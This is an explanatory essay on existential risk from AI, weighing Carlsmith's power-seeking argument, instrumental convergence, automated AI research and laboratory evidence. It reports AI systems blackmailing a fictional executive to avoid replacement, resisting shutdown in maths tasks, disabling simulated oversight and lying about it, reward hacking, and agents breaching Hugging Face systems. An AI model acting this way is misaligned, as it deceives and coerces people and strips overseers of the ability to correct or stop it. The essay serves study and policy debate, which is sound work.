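# Existential risk from AI: what is demonstrated, what is speculative, and how companies and governments decide

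## What it would mean to demonstrate an existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power or potential. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, told the UN Security Council that the companies building the most powerful systems concede that their products could cause catastrophe and have no convincing technical answer (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

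An official who hears such a warning must weigh a total loss with no past case to examine. Acting on the warning also has drawbacks. Rules for a danger nobody has measured may turn out useless or harmful, limits on where companies can deploy AI forgo some of its benefits, and people who work on extinction risk can't spend that time on fraud. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss the whole concern as overblown and speculative. It mostly approves, because it considers nearer harms more urgent. Its argument relied partly on the claims that AI progress had slowed and that dangerous systems were remote, which have held up poorly. But attention is still scarce, so the official needs to know what would count as demonstrating this risk.

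### The terms

Most of the warnings concern one route to catastrophe, loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Some of the experts they cite think such a scenario could end in human extinction, while others find that implausible. Loss of control and existential catastrophe overlap, but either can happen without the other. A system might escape and do enormous damage but still leave humanity able to recover. People might also use a perfectly obedient system to build a weapon that kills everyone.

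The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses a broader definition of loss of control. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) applies the term whenever people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. The loss doesn't have to be permanent, so an episode that lasts a weekend could qualify. People who agree on every fact about an incident can therefore still disagree about whether it was a loss of control. The stricter definition matters for existential risk.

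An agent is an AI model that uses tools to act over many steps with little human direction. It might write files, browse the web, run code or hand parts of a job to other agents.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The UN panel, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that this differs from an ordinary mistake because a system makes fewer errors from ignorance or confusion as it becomes more competent, but gets better at pursuing a wrong goal. None of this requires the system to be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's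 observable outputs and their effects.

People on both sides also confuse hazards, risks and realised harms. A hazard is anything that could cause harm. A risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A realised harm has already happened. For example, software that clones voices is a hazard. The risk to a given family depends on how likely they are to be fooled by a cloned voice and how much they would lose. Money that has already left a victim's account is a realised harm. Showing that a hazard exists therefore doesn't establish how large the risk is, and a hazard can exist before it has caused any harm.

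### Why counting past cases does not work

Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes. This works only if there are many past cases and future driving resembles past driving. Human extinction can have no recorded cases, because nobody would survive to record one. People could observe a permanent loss of human power, but too late to use that evidence to prevent it.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence of safety, because the warnings concern systems more capable than any that have existed yet.

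Researchers can still observe preconditions. Bengio and colleagues name three for loss of control: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Evaluators can test whether a model recognises that it is being tested, whether it can copy itself to another server, and what it does when a shortcut conflicts with an instruction. An auditor can list the permissions a company has granted to an agent.

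Even a full set of such observations would not be proof, because experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would be enough, or at what level. Someone could observe every precondition in a weak form and still not know how far the system was from the threshold.

### Four grades of support

Claims about AI dangers differ in how close anyone has come to observing the harm. The table sorts these claims into four grades and shows where two dangers fall. The entries on fraud and laboratory behaviour come from Bengio and colleagues, and the entry on the 2026 breach comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

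| Grade | What supports the claim | Fraud with cloned voices and faked video | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument alone | Reasoning about conditions nobody has observed | No longer needed | The step from today's failures to a permanent loss of control |
| Laboratory behaviour | Researchers create the conditions and record what happens | In one study, listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time | Models disabled simulated oversight, then gave false accounts of what they had done |
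| Incident outside the laboratory | Something goes wrong in a live system, with or without serious damage | Scammers pose as executives or relatives | Agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| Realised harm | The harm in question has occurred | Executives have transferred millions to fraudsters | None: no AI system has permanently escaped human control |

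AI fraud is a demonstrated harm, which puts it at the top of the scale, but it is poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues found that systematic data on its frequency and severity are scarce, partly because victims are too embarrassed to report it. Most of the evidence comes from databases that collect individual cases.

Each grade applies to a particular claim, not to a whole topic. The claim that models sometimes deceive their evaluators in tests has laboratory support. The claim that AI could permanently disempower humanity rests on argument, even if some premises of that argument now have better support than they used to. At the launch of the 2026 report, Bengio told the news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*) that several concerns had been purely theoretical until that year and now had empirical evidence behind them. That evidence strengthens the premises but does not by itself establish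 the conclusion, because the step from limited, recoverable misbehaviour to a permanent loss is still missing. The UN panel makes a similar distinction. It holds that the conditions for loss of control have now come together in a real system, but it neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable.

The higher grades also have drawbacks. In a laboratory, researchers can repeat a test and change one thing at a time, but the set-up may be artificial. For example, the models that disabled oversight were given a goal and told to achieve it "at all costs". An incident is real, but it happens once and has no control group, so people argue about the cause. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame the Hugging Face breach mainly on failed corporate oversight.

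The grades describe the kind of evidence behind a claim, not its probability. A speculative claim, which rests on argument about conditions not yet observed, can be very likely true. The designers of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima trusted the physics enough not to run a full test. The strength of such an argument depends on the theory behind it, and the theory is weaker for AI than for physics. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model, and often cannot explain why a model produces a given output. This weakens confident predictions of safety as much as confident predictions of catastrophe.

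### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the official's predicament the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. The UN panel's Preliminary Report of 2026, as summarized in beSpacific's *UN – Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks*, warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it.

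The dilemma is much milder for fraud, because governments can wait, see how the losses grow, and then change policy. The harm to victims in the meantime is real but bearable. Waiting does not give governments the same chance to learn when the harm is irreversible.

The evidence is also weakest for the most serious risks. Bengio and colleagues say that their evidence is uneven. Some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, have robust empirical support. For risks that may arise from future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies, and theoretical analysis, which fall in the bottom two grades of the table.

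They concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, a finding that should be cited with its date. Agents consistently failed on longer tasks and lost track of their own progress. Models could not dependably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, a step towards copying themselves. When models behaved in troubling ways in laboratories, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

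The report came out on 3 February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. According to the report, the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that pace it more than triples in a year. Its finding about what systems could not yet do therefore applies to those of 2025, not those of December 2026. Such findings soon go out of date in AI, whereas a finding that some harm has occurred stays true.

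Models had also become better by then at telling tests from real use and at finding loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could have gone unnoticed.

### Science, courts and speculation

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) gives a conflicted answer to whether decision-makers should relax their standards for what counts as evidence if the evidence will always lag. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and takes existential risk from AI very seriously. Yet her May 2026 essay largely defends the standards that keep such risks out of the scientific record.

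Cotra starts with courts, which exclude rumours about where the defendant was that night and discount the fact that the defendant seems shifty. An ideal Bayesian, who holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them on every piece of evidence, would use both. Scientists have similarly conservative norms about which evidence and arguments to admit, so science arrives at the truth much more slowly than an ideal reasoner would, and more slowly than some individuals did. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of global warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. By Cotra's reckoning, something like a scientific consensus took about eighty more years, and the first assessment report from the UN's climate panel came ninety-four years after his estimate.

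Cotra argues that people will never agree on their starting assumptions, so a process that finds evidence strong enough to outweigh them is valuable. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts at even odds and another at 1,000 to 1 against. Suggestive evidence with a ratio of 3 takes the first to 75% and the second to about 0.3%, so they still disagree. Evidence with a ratio of a million takes both to 99.9% or higher.

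The norms also guard against bias and conflicts of interest. Others can check whether a scientist registered her methods in advance and whether her results replicate, so they can rely less on her character, which they can't verify.

Cotra applies this to policy. When two sceptics argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, she strongly disagreed with them about the danger but had more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears. If governments based policy less closely on science, she guesses, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other crackpottery than thoughtful AI regulation. She writes that arguments about superintelligence are speculative and that society is right to distinguish them from established findings. She objects only to "speculative" as an insult meaning "obviously wrong", since Arrhenius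 was speculating too.

But she also thinks that in the case of AI, these same norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the field moves faster than careful study can follow. She gives an example from METR's own work, a randomised trial which found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make open-source programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid doing their normal work without AI.

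The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, shares Cotra's fears but rejects the distinction she defends. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can define a category of "speculative risk" and then give it lower priority. Cotra's position is harder to hold but probably sounder, because the category is real and most of the damage comes from treating the risks in it as less important.

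The Arrhenius example shows that a speculative argument can be correct decades before the consensus accepts it, but it does not help identify which speculative arguments are correct. Arrhenius is famous because he turned out to be right, and nobody keeps a comparable list of bold extrapolations that failed. The AI debate has at least one such failure. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and this had not happened by 2023.

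Cotra ends with some hope, because superintelligence is not arriving without warning. People used to debate whether anyone would build agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and people now do all three. There are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. She does not expect evidence as solid as that linking tobacco to lung cancer. But a consensus is whatever the relevant scientists agree on, and she thinks rapid AI progress could bring them to agree soon enough to support serious technical standards.

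That seems plausible for claims about existing systems, where a good experiment can settle a dispute in months. It is less clear for the most important claim, that today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether or how that would happen, and more experiments on today's models only partly address the question. Cotra also mentions checking whose predictions come true, which bears on future systems, but a track record takes time to build.

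## The argument from today's systems to catastrophe, step by step

No AI system has permanently escaped human control, so anyone who expects this to happen has to extrapolate from existing systems to future ones. One of the most careful attempts is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers who disagree can identify which premise they dispute. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so readers can now check how the premises have held up.

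### Six premises and a product

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Their plans are based on a reasonably accurate understanding of what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

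Each percentage below is conditional, meaning that it is the probability of the premise if all the premises above it are true.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith's credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than agents that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
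| Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

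He asks readers to treat these numbers as rough. When he used low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Small changes in the premises make a large difference. Raising each of the first five credences by ten points brings the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten points brings it to 2%. Few people could say with confidence whether their credence in a premise like these is 40% or 50%.

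### Why an AI system might seek power

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that would work against the people trying to correct them. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The usual reason to expect such resistance from AI is instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate goals, because some things help with almost any goal.

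For example, suppose a company tells an agent to keep a website online for a year. The agent can do this better with spare servers, money and administrator passwords, and it can't do it if someone switches it off. It could therefore seek these resources and resist shutdown without valuing its own survival or disliking anyone. Bostrom's list of intermediate goals includes resources and self-preservation, as well as better technology, improved thinking, and protection of the agent's current goals from change.

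Researchers have proved versions of this idea, and Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes several. Alex Turner and colleagues worked with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that for most reward functions, the best policy keeps a range of options open. Roughly, an agent that can still reach a hundred outcomes is more likely to find its favourite among them than a switched-off agent, which can reach only one. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to some agents that don't act optimally.

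But "most" here counts every possible reward function, and developers don't choose goals at random. They train systems on particular tasks and penalise the grabs for power that they notice. A count of all possible goals therefore doesn't answer the important question of how often the goals that emerge from real training favour power. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar came closer by studying trained agents, but their result covers only agents that learn a goal. A system might instead learn habits that resemble a goal in familiar situations but not in new ones.

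The inference also depends on assumptions about the agent's situation. An agent that cares only about finishing its current reply gains nothing from owning servers next year, so its goals must extend far enough into the future for power to be useful. The agent must also expect an attempt to seize power to succeed. If people would probably catch it and shut it down, cooperating serves almost any goal better. But the same agent might behave well for years after deployment and try to seize power only when the odds improve.

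Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to expect agents to seek power if they are strongly goal-directed, far-sighted and well placed to gain it. How closely real systems will fit that description is an empirical question.

### What the evidence looked like in 2023, and what has changed

Hadshar wrote her review for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. She searched the literature and interviewed six existential risk researchers, but no sceptics. She called the evidence concerning but inconclusive. One interviewee put about 60% of the weight on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, but admitted the figures were made up. Her review focused on misalignment and power-seeking, so it is mostly relevant to the middle of Carlsmith's argument.

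**Capable agents and the incentives to build them.** Hadshar discussed this step only briefly, and noted that the systems of 2023 might have been too weakly goal-directed to show the behaviour in question. There is now direct evidence, since companies sell agents, customers deploy them widely, and AI developers use them in their own research. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that planning agents would not be very useful and that collections of specialised tools would do most of the work instead. That now looks unlikely. It is still debatable whether current agents beat the best humans at enough of the tasks that bring power.

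Setting both of these premises to 100% and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives a product of about 10%. This is only a rough update, because his credences in the later premises depended partly on timing. He thought fifty years was a long time to make progress on alignment, and the agents have arrived much sooner.

**Whether safe agents are much harder to build.** Hadshar found strong evidence for one part of this claim, reward hacking, which she calls specification gaming. A public database held more than 70 examples. In one, an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash into the same targets because this scored more than finishing the race. Other cases harmed real people. A health-care screening system deployed in 2019 used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier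 than equally sick white patients. In one experiment, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes quite suddenly.

She found much weaker evidence that systems learn a wrong goal that happens to match the right one during training. All her examples came from demonstrations, including one similar to the moved-coin experiment. Nobody could look inside a system to confirm that it had learned a goal at all.

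Since then, laboratories have produced many more examples of models that deceive evaluators or get around oversight. These matter because a system that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere would look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith's premise is that safe agents are *much harder* to build than unsafe ones that people would be tempted to deploy. Measuring that difference would require building both at the relevant level of ability. The laboratory results do make the premise more plausible, and I would guess that they matter more to it than the formal proofs do.

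**Power-seeking in deployed systems.** In 2023 the evidence was thin. Some agents sought power in toy environments, and some language models said they wanted resources or wanted to avoid shutdown, but they could have been imitating their training text. Hadshar knew of no convincing real-world case. By late 2026 there are laboratory cases with far more capable models, and the Hugging Face breach occurred in live systems, although people dispute its cause. The damage so far is far below $1 trillion, which Carlsmith equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

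Carlsmith expected warning shots before any failure on that scale, and the chance that people would respond to them is one reason he gave this premise a 35% chance of being false. OpenAI responded to the breach by pausing part of its reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). One company's pause doesn't show how less careful companies would behave, and Carlsmith worried most about those.

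**From damage to disempowerment.** This step still rests on argument alone, as it did in 2023. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes how superhuman systems might either overwhelm humanity quickly or gradually accumulate more power and resources than people have. Carlsmith gave the premise a 40% probability because a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of ending human control, and people would have strong reasons to fix the problem. They might fail if capabilities rose too fast, if using safer methods made cautious developers fall behind, or if misaligned systems stayed hidden.

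**Whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe** is largely a question of values, so experiments can do little to settle it. Carlsmith put a 5% chance on it not being one, for example because AI systems might create a good future of their own accord. He also thinks sharing power with AI might eventually be right, provided people choose it knowingly.

### AI that builds AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine smarter than any human could design a still better machine, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This is the extreme form of recursive self-improvement. Carlsmith relies on it less than many earlier writers did and doesn't include it among his premises, but it would make two of them more likely by bringing highly capable agents sooner and leaving people less time to notice and correct failures. In a 2025 survey reported in Semafor's *Research and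 development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk.

AI agents already do some AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour; in June, agents had contributed less effort than people. But Help Net Security reports that agents rarely did high-level planning, and OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

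Anthropic's figures show a similar shift. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gave agents an unsolved safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents came close to solving it in 800 cumulative hours, after two human researchers had made modest progress in about a week.

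Agents did badly on a test with less well-defined questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a group including Sayash Kapoor gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, each agent had six days. They read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but struggled to choose which hypotheses deserved the computing time and to abandon dead ends. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

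Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the failure fits OpenAI's finding that people do most of the high-level planning. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Kapoor writes with Arvind Narayanan, explains the difference by saying that agents do well when they can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked, which they can't do in much research.

Such results are easy to overstate. In another experiment, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra rewrite the internal parameters of a small model from Alibaba, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva* points out that the researchers set the objective, one model changed a different one, and the change brought out an ability the small model already had. Socher, whose company is trying to build AI that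 improves itself, reserves the term "self-improvement" for systems with access to every stage of their own development. He also sees no path by which AI ends humanity, so someone can expect self-improvement without expecting catastrophe.

The best summary of the public record is *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, from the think tank RAND. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They could not tell how much this automation speeds up progress, because companies don't report it systematically. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* leaves open whether automated research will merely make familiar progress faster or change the nature of AI. Only a change in the nature of AI would come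 close to what Good had in mind, but faster progress would also leave less time to correct mistakes.

### Does multiplying the premises mislead?

One common complaint is that a long chain of premises makes almost anything look improbable. Ten premises at 90% each give only 35%. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total. They also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who really pictured a world where misaligned agents had already done a trillion dollars of damage might put the chance of disempowerment well above 40%. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if someone built dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. For that last reason, Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking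 AI.

A short argument can also lead to the opposite error, because a premise that contains several unstated conditions can make the conclusion look more probable than it is. Carlsmith adds that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI.

He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak support for his first estimate, because he was used to the longer version and tried to keep his numbers consistent. The list of premises is more useful than the final probability because it shows that most of his doubt was about how hard alignment would be and whether failures would scale, which are still the premises people disagree about.

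### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the link between capability and control in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising. But they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more, and that humans got theirs mainly from technology. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can do vastly more. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such technology and expect people using AI to stay about as capable as AI alone in most areas that matter.

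One can then prevent disaster either by stopping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power or by making sure that powerful systems have the right goals. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on the first and work on the second. Narayanan and Kapoor do the reverse. They would give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. They also think that ordinary business caution will filter out dangerous systems, since a robot that broke traffic laws when asked to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, would never get a more important job.

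Carlsmith partly agrees about intelligence. He notes that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but do not control what happens to them, and he defines his systems by their skill at tasks that bring power. The disagreement is mostly about whether existing institutions would contain the failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's filter works against clumsy systems but less well against one that behaves while people are watching. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and stress that defenders can examine a system's internals. The AI Futures Project disputes that control without alignment is enough.

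The evidence of 2026 doesn't favour Narayanan and Kapoor's account of caution. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents inside AI companies now have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, far more than the minimum access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Using agents this way also weakens their argument that adoption will be slow, because an AI company can put its own agents to work at once, without waiting for hospitals or banks to change how they operate. In a passage that O'Reilly quotes, they write that even recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern of slow spread. This may well hold for the wider economy, but *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will go on resembling earlier technologies.

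Their essay makes predictions that could count against it if wrong. They expect AI not to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It would be especially worrying if the second prediction clearly failed, because a system that could talk its operators into anything would get past many of their controls.

### Hidden assumptions

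A different criticism is that the argument looks plausible only because of what it leaves out. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many compared AI with humans as if the two were competitors, and a considerable number tied loss of control to consciousness or sentience without showing how a machine would acquire them. Papers often moved from discussing AI to discussing "artificial general intelligence" without a clear definition. Many calculated probabilities and dates, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look more precise than they are. Almost none discussed the chips, money, politics and corporate power on which any AI system depends.

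This is a useful checklist, and some of it applies to Carlsmith. His percentages can look more exact than they are, even with his warnings, and he says little about who owns the systems. But his argument doesn't need consciousness, and he defines the abilities he means instead of relying on "general intelligence". He also devotes whole sections to incentives, competition and deployment. Shortages of chips or money mainly affect his first premise and the timing, and the spread of agents has already resolved part of that objection.

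For their review, Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, but they acknowledge that work outside peer review dominates this debate. Finding weak assumptions in many papers also doesn't show that the strongest version of the argument shares them.

### Is it still speculation?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi argued that the existential-risk thesis remained a speculative hypothesis. He was criticizing the older argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, and he claimed that nobody had observed any of these steps. A year later, some of his claims have held up better than others.

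He was right that no system had shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and there is still no clear case on the public record. The nearest candidates are research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which generates and tests variants of its own code. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* reports that Sakana presents such projects as evidence that self-improvement is no longer purely theoretical. However, the projects run in controlled settings, and Sakana has an interest in making this claim because it is launching a laboratory on the subject.

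El Louadi also wrote that humans had originated every major architectural breakthrough of 2023 to 2025. Nothing disclosed since shows an AI designing a new kind of frontier model by itself. But his broader view that models are narrow and people supply all the ideas that matter is hard to defend now that agents have nearly solved an open research problem on which humans had made modest progress. His claim that models lacked strategic awareness was doubtful even at the time, because evaluators had already seen models distinguish tests from real use.

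His evidence for diminishing returns is weaker still. He compared rising research spending with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, whatever is happening to their other abilities. His point about smooth progress is better. The steady relationship between computing power and performance gave no sign of a sudden take-off, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require one.

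El Louadi further argued that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for most of that time no machine could do any AI research, so those years are very weak evidence about machines that can. He also called the existential-risk thesis a distraction from surveillance and concentrated corporate power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) traces the distraction argument to critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. The argument may be a fair complaint about how governments divide their attention, but it doesn't make any of the six premises less likely.

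The conclusion is still speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor define that word more exactly than El Louadi does, calling a risk speculative if further research could show that its true value is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. Catastrophic misalignment also fits this definition, though astronomical measurements can't resolve it. El Louadi's case is most open to challenge from new evidence on the human role in research, and OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

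## What laboratory experiments show

Carlsmith's argument depends on safe agents being much harder to build than dangerous ones that look safe. The newer evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in which models misbehave, and most of these experiments work in the same way. Researchers write a scenario in which misbehaviour would help the model, for example by letting it finish its task or avoid replacement. They connect the model to simulated tools, such as a company email account, run the scenario many times, and count the runs in which it misbehaves. They repeat the scenario because a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a threat in one run and a harmless email in the next.

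Such a count might show that a model can do something, that it tends to do it, or that it would do it in real use. One clear run is enough to show that it can, but a tendency is harder to establish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency a propensity and points out that a model may be able to do something when instructed but show no inclination to do it otherwise. Evidence of a propensity is therefore strongest when the behaviour also appears without researchers adjusting the situation until it does.

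How often a model misbehaves in real use also depends on how often the test situation arises. If companies run agents ten million times a day, one run in a million resembles the test scenario, and the model misbehaves in half of those, there would be five incidents a day. The experiment measures only how often the model misbehaves in the scenario, and usually nobody knows how often similar situations occur in real use.

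The number of runs matters too, especially when none of them shows bad behavior. If a model behaves well in all of 20 runs, the upper limit of a standard 95% confidence interval for its true rate of bad behavior in that scenario is still 16%. After 1,000 runs with no bad behavior, the limit is about 0.4%.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known experiment, *Agentic misalignment*, in June 2025. In it, 16 models from several companies each played an email-monitoring agent at a fictional firm. The agent could read all the firm's email and send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the firm was abandoning this goal and that a new executive would replace it that afternoon with a model that had opposite goals. The emails also showed that the executive was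 having an affair, but nobody told the agent to blackmail him.

Each model went through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80%, GPT-4o in 15% and Qwen3-235B in 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did with this prompt, but a small addition to it raised the model's rate to 12%.

Anthropic also varied the two pressures on the agent, the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals. When the replacement model shared the agent's goals and the agent had no assigned goal of its own, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive 86% of the time, while GPT-4.1 stopped entirely. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so finding out about the affair was not enough to cause blackmail. Something about the threat or the conflict caused it.

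A direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. That is a large reduction, but an employer would still find 37% too high.

The 96% figure comes from a scenario that the researchers had repeatedly revised to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also closed off alternatives by having the emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach. Anthropic acknowledges that putting the affair so close to the threat may have suggested to the models that they were meant to use it. The experiment shows conclusively that the models could resort to blackmail. It is also some evidence of a propensity to do so, since models from other companies did it in a scenario that nobody had tuned to them. It does not measure how often models do this in real use.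 Anthropic knew of no such case in deployment at the time and did not expect the behaviour to be common.

### Refusing to shut down

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran a simpler test in 2025. Models worked through a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, they received a message that the next request would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer more questions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for 13 models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

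Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate at which they resisted shutdown to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions.

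| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown message may come, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the maths, and of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
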